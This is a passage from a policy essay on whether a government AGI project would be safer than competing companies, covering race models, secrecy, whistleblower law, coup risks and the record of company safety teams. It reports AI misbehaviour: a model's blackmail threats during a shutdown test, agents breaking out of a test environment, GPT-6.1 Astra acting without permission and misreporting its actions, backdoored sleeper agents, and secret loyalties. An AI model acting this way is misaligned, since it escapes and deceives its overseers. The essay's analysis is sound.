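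The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1.5, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither knows any team's capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if each knows both. A state project's secrecy might therefore make its rivals a little less reckless, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also stop rivals from trusting each other enough to reach an agreement.

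The model leaves out a lot. Each team chooses its safety level once, so nobody can slow down after a frightening test result. There is no regulator, and merged teams don't become more capable by pooling their chips. The percentages are no more reliable than the invented numbers used to calculate them, but fewer teams and greater enmity would probably still have opposite effects in a more realistic model.

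### How much of its lead the project would have to spend

A simpler calculation, also with invented numbers, measures the lead in months. Say the American companies are 12 months ahead of China and would spend 3 of those months on caution. A state project gains another 4 months by pooling their chips, but China responds with its own project, which shortens the lead by 6 months. The state project then has a lead of 12 + 4 − 6, or 10 months.

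The companies spent 3 months, or 25% of their lead. To be more cautious than they were, the project has to spend more than 3 months of its 10-month lead, or over 30%. If it gave up the same share as the companies, it would spend only two and a half months and be less cautious. If China didn't respond at all, the project would have a 16-month lead and would need to spend only about 19% of it.

The result also depends on how many months the companies would have spent. The project would be more cautious than the companies only if it spent more than the share of its lead shown in the table, which assumes that pooling always adds 4 months.

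| Months the companies would spend | China takes back 2 (lead of 14) | China takes back 6 (lead of 10) | China takes back 10 (lead of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 21% | 30% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 50% | 83% |

People who want a merger could reasonably say that the top row is the realistic one. The 12 months are the lead over China, but a company with an American rival one month behind can spend only a month on caution before the rival overtakes it. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model by six weeks suggests that a leading company will spend some time on caution, but much less than 12 months. If the companies would spend only a month or so, even a fairly impatient state project might be more cautious.

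The bottom row is closer to what would happen under a strict law. If Congress made every company spend five months on tests, no company would fall behind its domestic rivals by testing, and a state project would have to use half of a ten-month lead to test for as long. A researcher's view of the project should therefore depend partly on whether she expects such a law.

Aschenbrenner's six months would be a quarter to half of a one- to two-year lead, so a project that behaved as he hopes might pass the 30% mark. But he was describing what a lead would make possible, and officials would still have to choose to use the lead that way.

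A state project might also get more or less safety work done per month than separate companies would. If it brought all the best safety researchers together and gave them more chips for their experiments, it might do in two months what the companies would do in three. It would then need to use only 20% of a ten-month lead. But if the work was secret, outside researchers couldn't find its mistakes, and two months of it might be worth less than two months of open work.

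### Whether racing defeats itself

China's response is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at present. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China doesn't talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, and now lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

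If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't racing to build AGI, the American companies have more time than many people in Washington think. A state project could then do more harm to the American lead, because it might provoke a Chinese effort that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the claim that it is already racing takes hold. Their evidence is mostly about public behaviour, however, and a secret Chinese project might look much the same from outside.

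Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would be a mistake even if, as its supporters believe, the first owner would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this. If China saw the United States about to succeed, it might therefore attack the data centres or try to steal the research. Successful theft would erase the American lead, while security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack.

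Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they see problems with all three. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it. The United States might try to hide its progress, but Katzke and Futerman, like Harris and Harris, think this would probably fail. China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a very close race, which they say would leave none of the safety buffer that people use to justify racing.

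They also think that the decisive advantage makes losing control more likely. A country could get that advantage only through a sudden leap in capability, because other countries could keep up with gradual improvement. After such a leap, methods that worked on weaker systems might stop working, and researchers would have very little time to develop new ones. A lead of months might therefore be least useful after a sudden leap, which is the situation that makes people want the lead.

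Nathan Sears, whose 2023 thesis Katzke and Futerman cite, gives a historical reason for doubt. He studied ten cases in which people described something as a threat to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the hole in the ozone layer and climate change. Governments tended to handle the threat badly when they treated it mainly as a matter of national security, and better when they saw it as a common danger, as they did with ozone. Ten cases aren't many, and governments may be more likely to treat a problem as a matter of national security when it is already hard to solve together.

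Futerman and other critics of Aschenbrenner plausibly argue that a state project would have trouble slowing down once it was ahead. To get funding, its supporters would have to persuade Congress that coming second was intolerable, and they would later have to persuade the same people that it was fine to slow down.

#### What a government would prefer

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had both held back. Katzke and Futerman say that the race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would.

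Ana and Ben were already in a trust dilemma, because each would have waited if the other had. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, two states that hold back get 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, racing is worth 1 + *p* and holding back is worth 10*p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. For Ana, releasing was also worth 1 + *p*, but waiting was worth only 3*p*, so she needed to be more than 50% confident that Ben would wait. The state needs less confidence because mutual restraint is worth so much more than winning.

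The important question is whether governments have payoffs like these. One critic of the paper replied that restraint might be better for both countries' citizens while racing was still better for their governments. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two authors with the Triple Risk paper, takes a position close to Katzke and Futerman's. It argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

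*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier result, in which the players race however large the possible disaster is. Ana's case shows roughly why. If she is sure that Ben is about to release a dangerous model, she will suffer from a disaster whichever of them causes it. The size of the disaster then makes no difference to whether she should go first, because she can only affect who gets the prize. This depends on her being sure about Ben. If her waiting would make him wait, the size of the disaster matters again.

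Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example of a government that would rather build a superintelligence than hold back. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence just as bad as losing control of their own, whether or not China keeps control of it, they will build.

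In the race model's terms, these officials have an enmity of 1. Suppose instead that they thought Chinese dominance was only 40% as bad as losing control, and that China would run the same 10% risk of losing control. Holding back would then have an expected harm of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.092, slightly less than the 0.1 for building, so they would hold back. They would do the same at any enmity below about 0.44.

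A safety researcher who joined the project could therefore make the government more willing to build AGI. If her work cut the risk of losing control from 10% to 5%, officials who had been about to hold back would now build it. Whether that was good overall would depend on whether China or a company would otherwise have built a more dangerous system.

Some people expect officials to accept much larger risks than 10%. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They say this would amount to "global Russian roulette" if several powers took the same gamble. They also expect rival states to sabotage any country's attempt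 to get sole control of superintelligence, which would use up some of a state project's lead.

Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that sabotage would work, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. They think war would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, which is also when the people running Aschenbrenner's project would want to slow down for six months.

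### What company heads and governments did in 2026

Events in 2026 give a researcher better evidence about how a US project would behave than the models do. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on slowing AI down. He asked for embedded evaluators, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, and he committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

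A company gives up little by saying it would slow down if everyone did, but Anthropic gave something up with its later delay. Not every company head felt the same way. Rendall and colleagues note that in August, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had written of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They write that his administration wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026), reported his remark that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord he signed with the companies on 29 September relies on them to police themselves.

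This matters for the 30% calculation because Trump, or officials who answer to him, would decide how much of its lead a US project gave up for caution. He will be in office until January 2029, which covers most of the period in which Aschenbrenner expects such a project to run. He may object to restricting private businesses but be more careful with a project of his own. He might also become more cautious after secret briefings about a model deceiving its makers. But a researcher who expected him to give up a third of an American lead would be relying on him to change his mind.

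Trump's government has been more willing to talk to China than its slogans suggest. On 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If the talks made each side less afraid of the other, enmity would fall and China might respond less strongly to a state project. The talks could also be useful without any agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other kinds of cooperation fail, and that it would make whichever country built AGI first more likely to know how to align it.

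A dialogue falls far short of the arrangement Katzke and Futerman want, in which each country could check that the other wasn't building superintelligence. They think such checks are feasible because a project of that size would be hard to hide and easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. Such checks would be harder to negotiate if the law founding an American project required it to beat China.

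On this evidence, a project of the kind that the US-China Commission recommended would probably be less cautious than the companies if it started under the present administration and the companies could otherwise give up three months of their lead for safety. This estimate could easily change. If the companies were only weeks apart and Congress refused to regulate them, they might give up almost no time for safety, and a state project could be more careful than they were without being very careful. If Congress passed the kind of law Amodei wants, then to be more cautious than the companies, the project would have to be much better than its founders have so far promised.

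## Checking who outside the project could see and object

If the project's leaders decided not to use any of their lead to proceed more cautiously, a researcher would want people outside the project to find out and push back. Frontier companies already have outsiders who do this, though those outsiders don't always see much. A classified project would have fewer of them, and its staff could go to prison for giving them the information they needed.

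### What outsiders can learn about a company

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it misbehaved in tests. These reports can be unflattering. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test with a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose him. Outside evaluators sometimes add their own findings, if the company gives them access. Once the model is on sale, anyone can test it, including rival companies.

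Most of this happens only when a company releases something, so outsiders usually learn least about the models that worry staff most. Two state laws fill part of the gap. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and a safety framework explaining how they measure and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, but the public can't read those summaries. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

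Congress might weaken these laws. A lobbyist and a Senate aide described a measure that would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a House bill to override only less strict state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Her version would also make developers disclose and audit work in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

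Outsiders have learned some of the most important facts about AI companies without the companies' permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible, as OpenAI's technical report later showed. Company staff have told journalists about unreleased models. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September added to the alarm in Washington while senators were negotiating a bill that would let the commerce secretary send auditors to test companies' products.

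### What classification would hide

American officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage they think its release would do to national security. A clearance makes someone eligible to see information up to a certain level, but she must also need it for her job, a requirement known as need to know. Officials can put especially sensitive work into separate compartments and list who is admitted to each one. A tester with a Top Secret clearance might know how well a model hacks into networks but not know what another team planned to do with the model, or that a third team had caught it lying.

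Compartments limit what a single spy can steal, but safety work often depends on someone connecting results that looked harmless separately. If only a few busy managers have access to all the relevant compartments, they may never make the connection.

The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so most company research is outside the classification system. Research under a government contract could usually be classified. Officials may not classify something just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but an outsider can't easily challenge the classification of a document they don't know exists.

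State disclosure laws wouldn't help much either. California's SB 53 lets developers remove material from their published reports to protect national security or comply with federal law, and the state can't make a federal agency publish anything. If the project kept its models for the government's own use, outside testers would have nothing to test. If companies sold the models that are safe to sell, as Harris and Harris suggest, outside testers could test those, but probably not the ones they most wanted to see.

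Aschenbrenner wants more openness than the Manhattan Project allowed, though not full public disclosure. In part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project," he points out that even the vice-president didn't know about the bomb project. Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president, by which time Soviet spies had been reporting on it to Stalin for years. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the AGI project's key officials. Senators could question them before they took office and refuse anyone who seemed reckless. But a confirmation hearing happens only once, so senators wouldn't learn from it about a bad test result two years later.

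Congress would have other ways to find out. It would control the project's budget, and its committees can hold closed hearings on secret programmes. But officials can restrict reports on the most sensitive military programmes to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Even members who know a secret may be unable to do much with it. Authorised overseers, including Senator Ron Wyden, knew for years that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but Wyden could only hint at it in public. The collection stopped only after Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor, illegally gave documents to journalists in 2013. A federal appeals court found in 2015 that the law didn't authorise the collection, and Congress ended it that year.

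Congress may also have to fight for information about a project that companies run. On 20 November 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that they must withhold anything the White House or an agency considers privileged, and could lose their contracts if they don't comply. *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in the same week the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress.

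The order covers tens of thousands of businesses, presumably including the six big AI developers that already have defence contracts. Executive privilege lets the president keep some communications from Congress and the courts. It has limits, but disputes over them can last for months or years, and Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period of AI development to last about one year.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their oversight plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. This is a good sign for a researcher who might join a project in 2027, but the project's contractors may not be free to answer Congress's questions.

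There is a case for secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else do it, and publishing a training method may help a rival build a dangerous system. Company system cards are also partly advertisements, and a classified report might be franker because no customer or investor would read it. Its readers could include government scientists with the power to demand more, and few officials have that kind of access to a private company's unreleased models today. A project could therefore get better official scrutiny than a company does, but almost none from the press, rivals or the public.

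### What a worried employee may lawfully do

Suppose a researcher finds a model hiding its reasoning from its testers, and her boss orders the training of the next, more capable model anyway. Probably no law forbids that order. Her options depend on who employs her.

At a company, a researcher can tell her managers, a regulator or a member of Congress, or she can resign and explain why. She mainly risks her job and her money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The same article describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated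 reason, which she denies. Cases like this are hard for employees to win because they have to show why the company dismissed them.

Current law does little to protect her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only from government employees. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of lawbreaking. SB 53 does protect some warnings about legal but dangerous work, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the danger must reach a "catastrophic" threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the law's coverage to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That would probably include the safety researcher,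 but not a colleague on the training team who saw the same thing.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would do more. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. It would let current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies report either a security weakness that might let foreigners steal the technology or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The researcher's complaint would fit the second category, even though her boss had broken no law.

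If her employer punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department, then sue in federal court if the department did nothing. Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists remedies including reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would also stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. This matters because AI companies' alleged use of severance and confidentiality agreements discourages staff from going to the government, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

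The bill hasn't passed. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Its best chance may be the amendment to the annual defence bill that Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed in June, which would also cover contractors and strengthen the remedies.

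Some of the researcher's rights might improve on a state project. If the Department of Energy employed her directly, the 1989 Act would protect her for reporting a substantial and specific danger. If she worked for one of its contractors, a separate law would protect her for making a similar report to Congress, the officials managing the contract, or an inspector general. An inspector general investigates a department from within and reports to both its head and Congress. No frontier company has anyone with comparable independence and legal power.

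None of these laws would let the researcher give classified information to anyone not cleared to see it. If the intelligence agencies ran the project, these laws would not normally apply. She would have to use a 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers, which gives an inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible and an "urgent concern". If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects her complaint, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first get instructions on how to contact them securely.

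The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and her boss could say that a disagreement over whether to train the next model is one. She would have a stronger case if the project had broken a written safety rule, so clear rules about when to stop would protect her better.

The procedure can work, but a president who dislikes the result can badly damage it. In August 2019, an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence didn't send it to Congress at first, because Justice Department lawyers had advised that he didn't have to. Congress received it about six weeks after it was filed, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. In January 2025, he dismissed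 about 17 more, including those at the Defense and Energy departments. A judge later ruled the 2025 dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

Retaliation is easier in classified work because an employer can end someone's career by suspending her clearance, without dismissing her. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the executive branch has broad discretion over clearances, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess these decisions since. Intelligence staff can appeal within the government if they think they lost a clearance for whistleblowing.

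A safety tester who worked directly for the government might also find it harder to prove retaliation, because courts have set a stricter test for federal employees who report wrongdoing as part of their normal duties. A bill that Grassley and Wyden proposed in March 2026 would let these employees use the same test as other government whistleblowers, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The stricter test was meant for people such as investigators and auditors, and it isn't clear that a court would apply it to someone who looked for faults in AI models.

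A researcher who gave secret test results to a newspaper could face up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act. Courts haven't let defendants argue that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, who worked for a National Security Agency contractor, got more than five years in 2018 for sending one report to journalists. A researcher could still resign and say publicly that she thought AI might kill everyone, since Coxon needed no secrets to say that. But she couldn't describe the test that had changed her mind, so people might reasonably doubt her. Officials could also require her to submit her writing about the work for review for the rest of her life.

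### One project and the people in charge of it

Other companies could also object. If Ben's model secretly favoured Ben, Ana's company would have experts who could look for evidence and a reason to publish it. Hadshar and Davidson argue that a merger would leave fewer people with that expertise and incentive.

Rivals can miss problems too. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave badly only when a trigger appeared, and standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. A rival that could only use Ben's finished product might never find the trigger. It might have a better chance if it hired someone who had worked for Ben, which would be harder if he ran the only project.

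Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a small group could use a single project to take power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which they wrote with Lukas Finnveden in April 2025, explains how this might happen even in an established democracy. The most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects. They would need AI that was better than the best people at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

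Such AI would make a coup easier in several ways. A leader could replace people who might disobey him with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could give AI a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to work for the government while serving one person. If that AI helped train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. A few people might also have the best systems to themselves, leaving everyone else with nothing strong enough to resist them.

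A single project would make the last two easier. Competing companies have to sell their best models before long or lose customers, so other people soon get something nearly as good. A project with no domestic rivals could keep its best model private, and fewer outsiders would have the knowledge to detect a hidden loyalty. The project would also be closer to the government. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single president can involve himself much more closely in one project than in five.

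To limit the damage, they suggest that the project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would adapt and sell them. A law could also stop it from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in news companies. But they think such limits would be easier to abandon than competition, because a company has to compete to survive, while a project keeps its promises only as long as its leaders choose to or someone forces them to. They say they haven't seen a plan that seems nearly robust enough to stop the project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

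Having several companies wouldn't necessarily keep power spread out. If one of them automated its research first, it might pull so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it. Hadshar and Davidson would prevent this by requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. They think how well a project is designed matters much more than how many projects there are. A project with outside scrutiny and shared models might be safer than several unregulated companies.

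Aschenbrenner considers the companies the greater danger. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government, and he notes that AI companies have few internal controls. Governments have constitutions, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have worked for centuries. He says the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. The special structures that AI companies invented to restrain themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days.

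He is right that the constitution has the better record, but that record depends partly on outsiders finding things out. Voters can't punish a decision they never hear of, and a court can't review one unless somebody knows enough to sue. Secrecy would therefore weaken several of the checks he relies on. The comparison with nuclear weapons is also reassuring for a reason that may not apply to AI. A president with nuclear weapons still needs people to run the tax office or arrest his opponents, and some of them may refuse.

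He also hopes that allied countries would share the project and provide further checks. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone without each other's consent. Britain had scientists inside the project and, in theory, a veto. In 1946, Congress passed a law that barred the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, and two years later the British gave up the veto. An ally could probably lose its place in an AGI project in the same way when its objections mattered most.

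### Staff who might refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight for him and civil servants to carry out his orders. *AI-enabled coups* treats this dependence as an important protection that advanced AI could remove. AI projects depend on their staff too. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way. They were defending their chief executive against the body meant to oversee him, so staff power doesn't always favour caution. But the episode shows that a leader of an AI company has needed his researchers' consent, or at least has been much more secure with it.

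This protection could shrink quickly as fewer people know about wrongdoing. Suppose 200 people know about serious wrongdoing, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If compartments reduce the number who know to 20, the chance falls to about 18%. If AI then takes over most of the work and only 5 people know, it falls to about 5%.

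People don't really decide independently. One resignation may encourage others, and colleagues' silence may discourage them. The 1% figure is also invented, and the real one would probably be lower where reporting to the wrong person could mean prison. Still, a secret project that used AI systems as researchers would have both compartments and automation, and each would reduce the number of people who could report anything.

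Automation would also reduce the harm that refusals do to the project. If people do all the research and half of them walk out, the project loses about half its research. If AI does 90% of it, the same walkout removes only about 5%. But the loss could be much larger if a few jobs still needed people and everything else depended on them. Those people could stop the project by leaving, and they might be harder to replace than any researcher is today. The check might therefore stay strong for a while and then disappear fairly suddenly once AI could do those jobs too.

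In a footnote to his argument about chief executives, Aschenbrenner says one of them could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. This is a good reason to worry about companies, but it also applies to the government project he supports. The project's leaders wouldn't need their researchers either, and if AI took over enough military work, they might not need the generals whose refusal he is counting on. For a while, a president would still need a large army that doesn't work for the project, whereas a chief executive has no army. Aschenbrenner's answer is therefore strongest early on, before the armed forces depend on the project's AI.

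The AI could take over some of the staff's role. Developers could train it to refuse orders to break the law or help someone seize power, as armies teach soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But the people who control its training could remove that refusal, and a government that wanted an obedient weapon might never ask for it. A safety researcher inside the project might be one of the few people able to test whether the AI would still refuse.

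## Judging inside influence from company safety teams

A researcher who tested the project's AI would still need its leaders to act on what she found. Nobody knows how often they would, because no government-run AGI project exists yet. The closest evidence comes from frontier AI companies, where safety staff have spent years trying to change their employers' decisions. Most of the public evidence is about OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023.

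Inside influence is the difference a researcher makes to a project's decisions by working on it. It is harder to judge than the quality of her work, because managers can ignore excellent research, and a safety team can get credit for a decision the company would have made anyway.

### Superalignment and the missing chips

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said it had no way to stop such an AI from going rogue. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher.

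Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received anything close to a fifth. His half-dozen sources said it relied on the ordinary computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. His sources spoke anonymously, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name.

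The promise was also too vague for anyone to enforce. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Because the promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the team's share of the total would have shrunk even on a generous reading. If the company had 100 chips that month and doubled its stock every year, a permanent allocation of 20 chips would have been 20% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth.

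Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In the statement that Fortune (2024) reported, he said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". A Lawfare commentary concluded that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously.

Office politics may explain part of it. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips grew worse after that, and they thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about computing power. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead described a change of approach, with more testing of models under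 development and less theory about future ones.

Whichever of these explanations is right, a public promise from the top of the company didn't protect the team when its leader lost favour or the company's priorities changed.

The team still produced some research. To study whether people could one day supervise AI smarter than themselves, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, mistakes included, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The strong model often did better than the weaker one, which was mildly encouraging. Kahn's source said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

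In August, Fortune (2024) named eight AGI safety researchers who had left OpenAI, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. The eight included Burns and John Schulman, another of the company's founders. If the most worried people leave first, those who stay have fewer allies and will find the next argument harder to win.

The resignations may also have done some good. Within weeks, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to advise on safety decisions across the company (Fortune, 2024). Altman left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI gave it the power to delay releases. Superalignment had never had that power, though its members would probably have preferred to keep their team and get the chips they were promised.

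### Two closed teams and a dropped pledge

Lists of OpenAI's broken promises often include its closure of two other teams, but neither is as clear a case. The AGI Readiness team, under Miles Brundage, advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that nobody, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think its leaders would dispute this.

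Brundage left after six years because he wanted to be more independent, found it hard to publish on everything he thought important, and believed he would have more effect from outside. He did not say that his managers had broken a commitment to him, so his departure is mild evidence against taking inside jobs. But he was a policy researcher, and an outsider can write about policy without seeing a model's weights. Someone who studies how unreleased models deceive their testers would lose more by leaving.

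In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven staff elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team seems to have done little alignment research. OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission, and TechCrunch, as quoted on the blog Ftrain, described its job as explaining that mission to the public and to staff. Closing the team may show what OpenAI thought of the mission, but it is almost no evidence of whether managers would listen to a safety tester.

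Anthropic's policy change that month matters more. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The new version dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

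It is as if Ana had promised to finish her tests whatever Ben did, and later said she would finish them only if she was well ahead of him. She might have a good reason, because if Ben is careless, her waiting lets a worse company set the pace. But a pledge to pause is most useful when the race is close, and the new policy doesn't require a pause then.

OpenAI never kept its promise of chips, whereas Anthropic dropped its pledge by publicly changing a written rule, and critics could read both versions. Yet within ten months of dropping the pledge, Anthropic had paused some of its training and then delayed a new model by six weeks. A company's written commitments therefore seem to be a poor guide to how careful it will be, since it may turn out more or less careful than they suggest.

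### Models held back

The best recent example of safety testing stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and inaccurately reported what it had done (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). It behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

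Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that persistence involves a trade-off. Developers want a model to keep going when a task gets hard, and 6.1 was less prone to giving up. But a persistent model may also work around a limit that its user set on purpose.

This looks like inside influence working as it should. Testers found a problem, the company gave up a launch, and the head of the safety team explained why in public. However, customers don't want an agent that ignores instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Journalists and politicians were also scrutinizing the company over its agents' break-ins. The case doesn't show what the company would have done if the model had been dangerous but very good for business.

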